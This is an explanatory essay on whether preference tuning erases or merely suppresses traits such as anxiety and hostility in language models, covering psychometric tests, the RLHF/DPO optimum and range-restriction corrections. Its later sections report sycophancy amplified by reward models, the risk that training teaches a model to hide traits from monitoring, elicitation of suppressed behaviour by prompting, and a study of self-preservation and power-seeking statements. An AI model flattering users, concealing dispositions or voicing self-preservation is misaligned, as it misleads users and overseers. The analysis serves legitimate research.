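# Whether preference tuning puts undesirable traits in language models beyond the reach of elicitation

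## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Developers of AI assistants use preference tuning to make a language model more likely to give the responses that people or AI judges prefer. Tuned models tend to describe themselves favourably. When asked, they usually deny that they often feel tense or are quick to anger. A model playing a character can answer quite differently. In one exchange in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a model in a persona strongly agreed that it gets irritated easily, and attributed this to "a bit of a temper".

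A drastic explanation for the assistant's calm answers is that preference tuning narrows the range of disfavoured traits (those most people rate as undesirable, such as anxiety, hostility or callousness) so much that no test can measure them and no prompt can bring them out. A milder explanation is that training may have changed only the model's default manner. Another is that the model may have learned which answers look good. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) reports that researchers observed a bias towards such answers once a model had seen enough questions to recognise a personality survey.

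"Trait" here means a stable tendency in a model's responses. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research using psychological tests on language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) likewise study patterns in what models write and make no claim about feelings behind them.

### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. This produces a base model, which will continue an angry letter as readily as a recipe. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses.

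Preference tuning comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to favour answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers). Some developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

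Most studies of personality in language models compare only the base model with the finished one. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six base models with their finished versions and found the finished ones more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. But the training in between could include instruction tuning, RLHF or DPO, and the comparison cannot show which of them changed the scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that their own comparisons of this type "bundle stages and cannot locate a change".

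A few developers publish the model as it stood after each stage of training. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested one small model in this way. Instruction tuning lowered its neuroticism score by 16.5 points and its psychopathy score by 49.8; preference tuning with DPO then changed them by +2.7 and −1.4. Preference tuning seems to have had almost no effect here, but the preference data contained about as many high-trait as low-trait responses, so they gave the model little push either way. When the data favour one side, the effect can be very large. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) applied DPO to Google's Gemma model using 280 pairs of one calm and one frustrated response, and the share of highly frustrated responses in their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%.

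Comparing published stages does not fully show what preference tuning does, because the data usually change along with the method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that such comparisons "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective". Most evidence about tuned models therefore concerns post-training as a whole, and only a few experiments bear on preference tuning itself.

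### The traits and the questionnaires

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People high in neuroticism feel fear, anger and sadness more readily and cope less well with stress. The Dark Triad consists of three socially adverse traits: Machiavellianism (a cynical outlook and strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsivity, thrill-seeking and low empathy).

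Disfavoured traits fall in different places on this map. Anxiety, the tendency to worry and feel tense, is a facet of neuroticism. So is angry hostility, which the scoring guide in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes as the ease of experiencing anger and frustration. But hostility also belongs partly under low agreeableness. According to *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression*, earlier research typically ties feeling anger to neuroticism and expressing it to agreeableness. The two questions in the opening example therefore test different things, which a total neuroticism score does not separate. Lee and colleagues list low anxiety as a facet of psychopathy, so training that makes a model calmer moves it towards psychopathy on that one facet.

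The usual instrument is a list of short statements. *Withdrawn and wired* quotes the items "Worry about things" and "Get angry easily". The respondent rates each statement, often on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scorer turns the ratings into numbers, reverses those for statements like "I seldom feel blue", where agreement means less of the trait, and adds them up. On a five-point scale, scores for a facet with eight items run from 8 to 40. Researchers give the same items to a model by putting the statement and the scale into a prompt and asking for a number.

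Other tests have the model choose an action instead of describing itself. TRAIT, built by Lee and colleagues, has 8,000 items. Each describes a situation and offers four possible actions, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The score reflects how strongly the model favours the high-trait actions.

### Four claims

The statement that preference tuning removes a disfavoured trait can mean any of these:

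- Lower average: with nothing in the prompt asking for the trait, the tuned model shows less of it than the base model did.
- Narrower spread: scores on the trait vary less than they did before.
- Smaller internal representation: the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, differ less between more and less of the trait.
- Out of reach: no prompt, change to the activations or further training brings the trait back above some low level.

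An invented example keeps them apart. A base model takes a hostility questionnaire fifty times, scored from 1 to 5. Researchers also measure how far its activations for hostile text lie from those for friendly text, in arbitrary units, and then look for the highest score they can produce by any means. Four developers each tune a copy of the model, with these results:

| Model | Average | Range over fifty runs | Internal gap, hostile to friendly | Highest score produced |
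|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Lower average only | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Narrower spread as well | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Smaller representation as well | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Out of reach as well | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 4 | 2.0 |

The model with only a lower average has shifted down the scale but varies as much as before. The one with a narrower spread almost never sounds hostile, but it still distinguishes hostile text from friendly text as sharply as the base model does, which it needs to do to summarise a quarrel. In the model whose internal gap has shrunk to 4, later parts of the network may still respond to the weaker signal, so a request to play a bitter landlord still works. Only the model in the last row fits the drastic explanation, and a questionnaire given to the model in its default state cannot distinguish it from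 the two rows above.

The claims also don't have to become true in that order. A model could refuse every request to play a hostile character while its internal gap stayed at 10. Prompting would then fail to elicit hostility, but someone who could alter the activations or train the model further might still elicit it easily. So "out of reach" means little without a named method. A failed attempt is also evidence only about the methods tried. Lee and colleagues found that it was hard to produce high psychopathy and neuroticism with simple prompts, but better prompts might work.

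A model can have a low baseline score on a trait and still have a wide reachable range. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used TRAIT to test a model that had learned an invented word in training. The model scored low on all three Dark Triad traits by default, but near the top of the scale when the word was in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Because training gave this model its cue, the result doesn't prove that ordinary assistants have one.

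### Three kinds of spread

"Narrower spread" is itself ambiguous, because there are at least three things to take the spread of.

It can mean differences across models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and studied how the models differed. Overall, the models differed less when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human, even without any retraining. If every company tunes towards the same pleasant assistant, this spread will shrink, but that wouldn't show what any single model can be made to do.

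It can also mean differences across repeated answers from one model. Han and colleagues collected 27 answers to each item from each model, using three prompts, three randomness settings and three runs of each combination. Variability was significantly lower in the finished models for neuroticism and most other traits, though not for agreeableness. Such a drop means the default has become steadier, but a model that describes itself consistently may still be able to portray many other personalities.

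The repertoire is the spread across personas played by one model. It bears most directly on whether a trait is out of reach, but it is easy to misread. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on personal essays and had them answer a questionnaire as 32 different personality types. Variance across the types fell by roughly 15 to 33%, which they took as a sign of more reliable measurement. But because the types are supposed to differ, the smaller variance could equally mean that the models had become worse at telling them apart.

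The remedy is to estimate the kinds of spread separately. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) has a simple way of doing so. It treats the answer $Y_{ior}$ of persona $i$ to question $o$ on repetition $r$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ior} = \mu_o + u_{io} + \epsilon_{ior}$$

Here $\mu_o$ is the average answer to the question, $u_{io}$ is the persona's stable difference from that average, and $\epsilon_{ior}$ is the variation from one repetition to the next. The share of variance that comes from the personas is the intraclass correlation:

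$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that a persona gives identical answers every time. But because the ICC is a ratio, it can stay the same while the range of personas shrinks. If the variance between personas is 4 and the variance within them is 1, the ICC is 0.8. If tuning cuts both variances to a tenth, the ICC is still 0.8, although the personas are much closer together. A study of shrinking range therefore has to report the variances themselves.

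Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, separated all three kinds of variation in one experiment. Seven tuned models completed a 0-to-36 self-report scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) while playing people with low, moderate or high symptoms, or with no persona. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the choice of model for 0.3%, and the remaining variation between runs for 6.8%. Average scores rose from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. These proportions depend on how far apart the researchers set the personas, and results for ADHD symptoms may not carry over to hostility. Still, a comparison between models alone would have shown almost no spread, even though the models covered most of the scale when asked to play different personas.

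The different spreads can even move in opposite directions. In OLMo-3, an open model with published training stages, Zhou and colleagues found that DPO, the preference-tuning step, made the effect of changing a persona's attributes 1.8 times as large, measured in the log odds of the model's answers, so it widened the differences between personas. Some of that increase may come from a general gain in confidence, which would enlarge the log odds of all the model's answers. Also, most of the 57 attributes were things like demographics, values and habits, not disfavoured traits.

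### Why the answer matters

Auditors need to know which of the four claims holds because the usual test measures a model only under ordinary prompts. A low hostility score is reassuring if training has put hostility out of reach, but if training has only lowered the average, the score is weak evidence of how the model will behave after a long argument, an unusual instruction or another round of training. Auditors also have reason to check traits one at a time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that training can raise or lower a trait that isn't an explicit part of the reward, if the trait happens to be correlated with responses that earn reward.

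Researchers who use models to simulate people have the opposite worry, that undesirable traits can no longer be elicited, because a simulated population without anxious or hostile members misrepresents a real one. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found that instruction tuning helps on questions where most people agree, but that the benefit shrinks and then reverses as people disagree more. If tuning has only narrowed the model's default behaviour, a good persona prompt might fix the problem, but if the model can no longer produce the full range of traits, some simulations would be impossible.

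A further question is whether training removed a disposition or taught the model to hide it. Soligo and colleagues raise this about their own treatment of Gemma, since a model that stayed angry but stopped showing it would be harder to monitor. Their internal measurements suggest that the treatment weakened the emotional states as well as their expression. But when they had the treated model continue text that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, a rate comparable to the base model's.

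## What the training objective predicts for disfavoured traits

RLHF and DPO follow different procedures but have the same optimum. We can calculate how often a perfectly tuned model would show a disfavoured trait from how often the model showed it before preference tuning and how much less reward replies with the trait earn. This rate is usually small but never zero, and it changes with the prompt.

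### From comparisons to a tuned model

Two raters who compare the same pair of replies may disagree. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, treats the choice as partly random and gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, here the reward $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this model to describe raters' choices. If two replies have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

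$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by five points has a 99.3% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely.

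In RLHF, a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, written $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model. The distance between the two models is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own replies. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

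The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right), \qquad \pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta} \,/\, Z$$

where $Z$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. Nothing in the first term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The tuned probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers a helpful way to read this: the reference model acts as the prior belief, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it.

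The same result explains why DPO needs no reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, $Z$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. The formula then expresses the raters' choices in terms of the language model alone, and DPO fits the model to those choices directly. The same calculation therefore gives the target of both methods, although they can produce different models in practice.

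### An anxious reply before and after tuning

Suppose that every reply to a question about a coming exam is either anxious or calm. The reference model gives an anxious one 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and every anxious reply earns $5\beta$ less reward than every calm one. Dividing the formula for anxious replies by the formula for calm ones removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

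The odds fall by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, to roughly 1 in 1,340. The tuned model gives an anxious reply 0.075% of the time.

Now the user asks the model to play a panicking student, which raises the reference probability to 90%. If the reward gap is unchanged, the tuned odds are 9/148, a probability of 5.7%. That is still low for a model told to panic, but 76 times the rate on the neutral prompt.

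The gap will probably change, though. A reward model that favours following instructions will give a calm reply to this request a lower score. If that reduction equals the penalty for sounding anxious, the gap disappears and the tuned model produces panicked replies as often as the reference model did. The table adds two cases in between.

| Prompt | Anxious replies, reference model | Reward gap | Anxious replies, tuned model |
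|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10% | $5\beta$ | 0.075% |
| Request for a panicking student | 90% | $5\beta$ | 5.7% |
| Same request, obedience offsets half the gap | 90% | $2.5\beta$ | 42% |
| Same request, obedience offsets all of it | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Long anxious text to continue | 99.9% | $5\beta$ | 87% |

A gap of $5\beta$ can come from a mild preference. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is half a point of reward, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters choose the calm reply just 62% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, for two competing replies, the optimum multiplies each one's reference probability by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta$ at 0.1 that is the tenth power, so if the two replies start out equally likely, the 62% majority makes the optimum favour the calm reply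 more than 99% of the time.

### Suppression without erasure

An exponential is always positive, so any reply that has some probability in the reference model keeps some in the tuned model, however low its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for this type of objective in general. Tuning of this kind therefore makes a disfavoured trait less likely but does not remove it.

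Of the four claims, the calculation supports a lower average and, on neutral prompts, a narrower spread. For a trait that a reply either shows or doesn't, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.09 to less than 0.001 in the example. The calculation does not support the claim that the trait is out of reach, since the same model can panic 90% of the time under another prompt. The repertoire across personas can even grow if the reward model favours staying in character, because a change of persona then shifts the reward gap as well as the reference odds, and dividing the gap by a small $\beta$ magnifies its shift. This may partly explain why DPO widened the differences between personas in the OLMo-3 model that Zhou and colleagues studied.

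The formula contains only the probabilities of replies, so it doesn't directly imply anything about internal representations. Two networks could produce identical probabilities from different activations. There is some reason to expect the distinction between hostile and friendly text to survive, since a network that makes only hostile replies less likely must have some way of distinguishing them from friendly ones. But this is a guess about how networks solve the problem, and it can be settled only by measurement.

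The reward doesn't have to target a trait to change it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact expression for how far the optimum moves any behaviour. Sycophancy, their own subject, is a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. If a share $p$ of the reference model's replies shows the behaviour, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\left(m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}\right)$$

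where $m_{\text{with}}$ and $m_{\text{without}}$ are the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity here.) When rewards differ little, the factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change small for a behaviour that the reference model almost always or almost never shows. A large reward gap can outweigh it, as in the last row of the table, where the share falls from 99.9% to 87%.

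Tuning can make a model more anxious even when raters generally dislike anxious replies. The averages are taken over an exponential of the reward, so a few replies with very high reward can outweigh many with low reward. Suppose nine in ten anxious replies score $5\beta$ below the calm ones, as before, but the tenth is unusually thorough and scores $3\beta$ above them. Anxious replies then score $4.2\beta$ lower on average, yet tuning raises their share from 10% to 18%.

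If suppressed behaviour keeps some probability, a suitable prompt might always bring it back. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. If the ill-behaved component has any weight at all and its text differs enough from the other's, some prompt will make the model behave almost entirely like it, and longer prompts do this more reliably. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved component raises the odds that the rest of the text comes from it too. If every sentence tripled the odds, seven would raise the probability of the anxious reply from 0.075% to about 62%.

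The result depends heavily on the mixture assumption. A real tuned model may have learned to respond to hostile text in a prompt by calming things down, in which case adding more of it won't keep making a hostile reply more likely. The theorem also proves only that some prompt elicits the trait, and that prompt may be long, strange or hard to find.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

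A non-zero probability does not guarantee that a reply will appear in practice. Language models give every possible next token some probability, so no reply has a probability of exactly zero, but $10^{-30}$ is effectively zero for anyone sampling replies. The objective also does very little to keep a rare reply at its ideal rate. In the exam example, a model that never gave an anxious reply to the neutral question would fall short of the maximum by only $0.00075\beta$. Such a small difference has little effect on training with limited time and samples, which can leave the actual rate well above or well below 0.075%.

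The KL penalty may be weak or absent. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). Developers sometimes leave it out, as in the last reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, which rewards answers that a computer can check. Where there is a penalty, a small $\beta$ lets slight differences in reward dominate. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this comes from the target distribution rather than the algorithm. With weak regularisation, the ideal distribution is concentrated on a few replies, so better optimisation will not restore variety. Equal rewards don't restore it either, because two replies with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, and one that started out rare stays rare.

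A real network may also be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small $\beta$ then favours whichever reachable model has the highest average reward, even if its outputs are much less varied than the ideal. However, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that, in the case it analyses, a KL penalty stops probabilities from becoming arbitrarily small, though it also lowers training accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than their target, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

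Much of the narrowing may also happen before preference tuning, during the training that produces the reference model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 replies per prompt from Olmo 3 after each stage and measured how much they differed in meaning. In the version trained on worked reasoning from two teacher models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO only another 4%. In the version with more varied training data, the losses were 38% and 23%. If anxious replies are among those that supervised fine-tuning suppresses, their reference probability in the formula is already far below their probability under the base model.

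These figures measure variety in summaries, code, mathematics and stories more than in personality, and some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone. The loss was also partly reversible. The second version started from the first version's fine-tuned weights, and further supervised training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

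Trained models probably depart most seriously from the formula on prompts that training never covered. The formula optimises each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer to one question without affecting the others. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one may or may not carry over to others.

Soligo and colleagues' treatment of Gemma gives a rough idea of how much suppression can vary between contexts. The treatment reduced highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, a 179-fold cut in the odds. When the treated model had to continue extremely frustrated text, it still responded with high frustration 38% of the time. If the treatment cut the odds by the same factor there, the untreated model would have continued about 99% of such texts with high frustration. That is possible, but the suppression may instead have been weaker in a context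 unlike the training examples.

Spillover can also make a trait harder to elicit than the formula implies. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. The multiple-choice training questions did not specify which side to take, so the formula gives no reason to expect a change on prompts that do. Yet when tested on such prompts during training, the models increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side they were instructed to take. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty strengthened the effect in RLHF and DPO.

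The models had largely stopped recognising which answer belonged to the opposing side, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In the final Llama-3.1 models, after supervised fine-tuning, both recognition and the ability to follow either instruction were close to zero. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained these models to identify which answer expressed which view, without asking them to adopt one. Both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, while the trained default mostly remained. The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

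This is the best evidence here that one-sided tuning can make a view harder to elicit by prompting as well as less common by default, so the formula's favourable prediction about persona prompts needs testing case by case. A little further training brought the opposing view back, so it wasn't beyond the reach of every method. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more one-sided tuning. The experiment also pushed much harder in a single direction than ordinary post-training does, and it targeted values that reasonable people hold, which raters would have less reason to penalise than hostility.

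### What reward signals favour

All of this assumes that raters and reward models mark down anxiety, hostility or callousness, which is an empirical question. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment with real users, bears on part of this question. The researchers took a Llama model that Meta had already preference-tuned and applied more DPO, using ratings that people from many countries had given in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the original and retuned models without knowing which was which. An AI grader scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, and the researchers estimated how each trait related to people's ratings of the conversations, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

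| Trait | Change after tuning (1–10 scale) | Effect of one extra point on rating (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | none detected |

Tuning raised the three traits that people rewarded, as the theory predicts. Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) grew the most, although it had the smallest effect on ratings of the three. This is consistent with the theory because the size of a shift also depends on how common the trait was to begin with and on what else correlates with reward. Opinionatedness fell slightly even though it had no detectable effect on ratings. The experiment supports the mechanism and suggests that tuning pushes models towards warmth and agreement, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for anxiety or hostility,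 which Kirk and colleagues did not measure.

Reward models add biases of their own. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user hints at a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, so the gap in scores predicted the direction of change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models scored the more structured of two replies higher 89.5% of the time, and traced biases of this kind to the training data. Because a reply's tone is scored together with its length and structure, a long, well-organised reply full of worries could outscore a short calm one, which might explain the thorough, anxious replies in the earlier example.

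Errors like these also limit what the KL penalty can do. A learned reward always contains some error, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, where a few replies get scores that are far too high. If some of those replies are hostile, tuning could make hostility more common.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that bears more directly on disfavoured traits. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic generated nearly 20,000 questions for each of five problematic tendencies: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, risk-seeking, and a model's insistence that it has its own identity. A language model, in place of human judges, compared pairs of replies using short written principles,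 such as choosing the reply that shows less desire for power. The researchers then trained a preference model on these choices.

The researchers then tested the preference model on statements about other traits by having it score "yes" and "no" as answers to whether an assistant would say each one. It also tended to score "no" higher for statements expressing Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, although it had not been trained on any of these traits. A reward signal meant to discourage a few bad traits can therefore extend to the whole Dark Triad. It will also reward flattering answers to something very close to a personality questionnaire, regardless of how the model behaves elsewhere.

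The preference model trained on the five tendencies did reasonably well on neuroticism. Two others, trained on the broad principle of doing what is best for humanity, struggled with it, although they did well on most other traits. Their difficulty seems plausible, because a worried assistant is not an obvious threat to humanity. The formula predicts no suppression when there is no reward gap, so a developer's choice of principles could leave a model much less callous but about as anxious as before.

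Kundu and colleagues used one of these broad preference models to train an assistant, with no reward for being helpful. Asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the assistant initially picked immortality. After 250 training steps, it replied that it could not answer questions about preferences at all. The reward had favoured replies that stated no dangerous desire, and refusing to answer was one way to meet that criterion. This change in the assistant's answers complicates any later test.

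## How a restricted range distorts measurement

A model that answers every question may still be hard to test, because its answers may vary too little. Psychologists call this range restriction, which occurs when the group they tested has a narrower spread of scores than the group they want to draw conclusions about. Range restriction makes correlations look weaker and tests look less reliable, even when the trait matters just as much.

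### Range restriction in hiring

An employer wants to know whether an aptitude test predicts performance at work. But it has performance records only for the people it hired, and it hired the ones with high scores. Le and Schmidt (2006) trace discussion of this problem to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903.

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps came close to running the ideal experiment when it let 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their aptitude test scores. Carretta and Ree (2021) recount in *Correction for Range Restriction* that, among the men who would have met the standard in force at the end of the war, some tests seemed useless and one correlated negatively with success. In the full group, every test predicted success, and the negative correlation became positive.

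The size of the distortion is easy to calculate under two assumptions. The relation between test score and performance must be a straight line (linearity), and performance must scatter equally widely around that line at every score (homoscedasticity). Selecting people by test score then leaves the line and the scatter as they were and narrows only the spread of the scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation among all applicants, and $u$ the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among those hired is

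$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If test scores and job performance correlate at 0.50 and each has a variance of 1, the regression line accounts for 0.25 of the variance in performance and the scatter around it for 0.75. If hiring then halves the standard deviation of test scores, the line accounts for only 0.0625, while the scatter stays at 0.75. The correlation drops to about 0.28, although the same difference in test scores still predicts the same difference in performance.

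Reliability suffers even more. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between respondents, as opposed to measurement error. A test with a reliability of 0.80 and a variance of 1 has 0.80 of real variance and 0.20 of error. Halving the spread cuts the total variance to 0.25. If the error is still 0.20, only 0.05 is left for real differences, and the reliability is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. In general, a reliability of $R$ becomes

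$$R' = 1 - \frac{1-R}{u^2}$$

A hostility questionnaire might fail to predict hostile behaviour across a set of tuned models just because their scores all fall within a narrow band. This failure would not show that the questionnaire is bad or that the models have no hostility left to measure.

### The standard correction

If we know how much selection narrowed the spread, we can run the calculation backwards. The best-known formula is Case 2 from Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook on personnel selection. With $U = 1/u$, it estimates the correlation in the full group as

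$$\hat\rho = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2U^2}}$$

Putting a correlation of 0.28 and a $U$ of 2 into the formula gives back 0.50. According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula assumes a linear relation, equal scatter, and selection on the test score alone. If the employer chose people by interview, and interview ratings correlate with test scores, the restriction is indirect and needs a different formula. Sackett and Yang published a typology of such situations in 2000. Carretta and Ree credit them with introducing researchers to a little-known 1972 formula for cases where the selection variable is unknown.

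The analyst also has to choose the right wider group. Carretta and Ree describe a law school that wants to know how well an admissions test predicts first-year grades. If the school uses the spread of scores from national norms, it will probably overcorrect, because its question is about its own applicants.

Correcting for a restricted range helps when it is done with care. Carretta and Ree cite a study by Held and Foley, who used 147,288 US Navy enlistment records and varied the share of people selected from 100% down to 10%. Every corrected correlation was closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, though accuracy declined when selection was severe.

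When selection is severe, correcting for it also magnifies chance error. In a teaching example from Carretta and Ree, an entrance test correlates 0.05 with grades among 61 physics students and 0.27 among 61 sociology students, whose scores are four times as spread out. They report corrected values of 0.41 and 0.40 and conclude that the test works equally well for both groups. (With the spreads they describe, the formula gives about 0.30 for physics.) But a correlation of 0.05 in a sample of 61 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.30, which the same correction stretches to roughly −0.79 to 0.89. The physics students' scores therefore provide almost no information about the test, and no formula can make up for that.

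Specialists also disagree about how much to correct. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that decades of research had overcorrected. Most of the underlying studies tested current employees, whose employers had usually hired them on some other basis, so the spread of their scores should be at least 90% of the spread among applicants. But earlier reviews had applied correction factors from studies of applicants, where selection can narrow the range much more. Without those corrections, the relations between selection tests and job performance were "considerably lower than previously thought". According to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the field's professional society, the best predictor may now be the structured interview, not cognitive ability.

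In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) replied that leaving out the correction amounts to assuming there was no restriction. They put the typical ratio of spreads at about 0.90 for personality traits and 0.70 for cognitive ability. Under Case 2, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.33 with the first ratio and 0.41 with the second. Nobody has comparable ratios for language models.

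### Why tuning is not selection

The correction for range restriction works only if the relation between answers and behaviour stays the same. Preference tuning can change that relation because it changes the model itself, whereas hiring only removes people from the sample.

Suppose a base model plays 100 characters, and the characters' ratings of their own hostility correlate 0.50 with the hostility of their messages. After tuning, the spread of the self-ratings is half what it was. If the spread had halved because someone dropped the characters with extreme ratings, the correlation would be about 0.28, and the Case 2 formula would restore it to 0.50. But tuning may instead have taught the model to move every rating halfway to the bottom of the scale while leaving the messages unchanged. The characters would keep their order and relative distances, so the correlation would still be 0.50,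 and the formula would wrongly raise it to 0.76. Or the tuned model may give low ratings at random. The true correlation would then be zero, and the formula could only enlarge any chance correlation in the sample. The spread is halved in all three scenarios, so we can't use it to decide which correction to make, if any.

The choice of wider group is also unclear. One could compare the tuned model with its base model, with human respondents, or with the tuned model under every persona prompt anyone can think of. Each choice gives a different $U$ and is suited to a different question.

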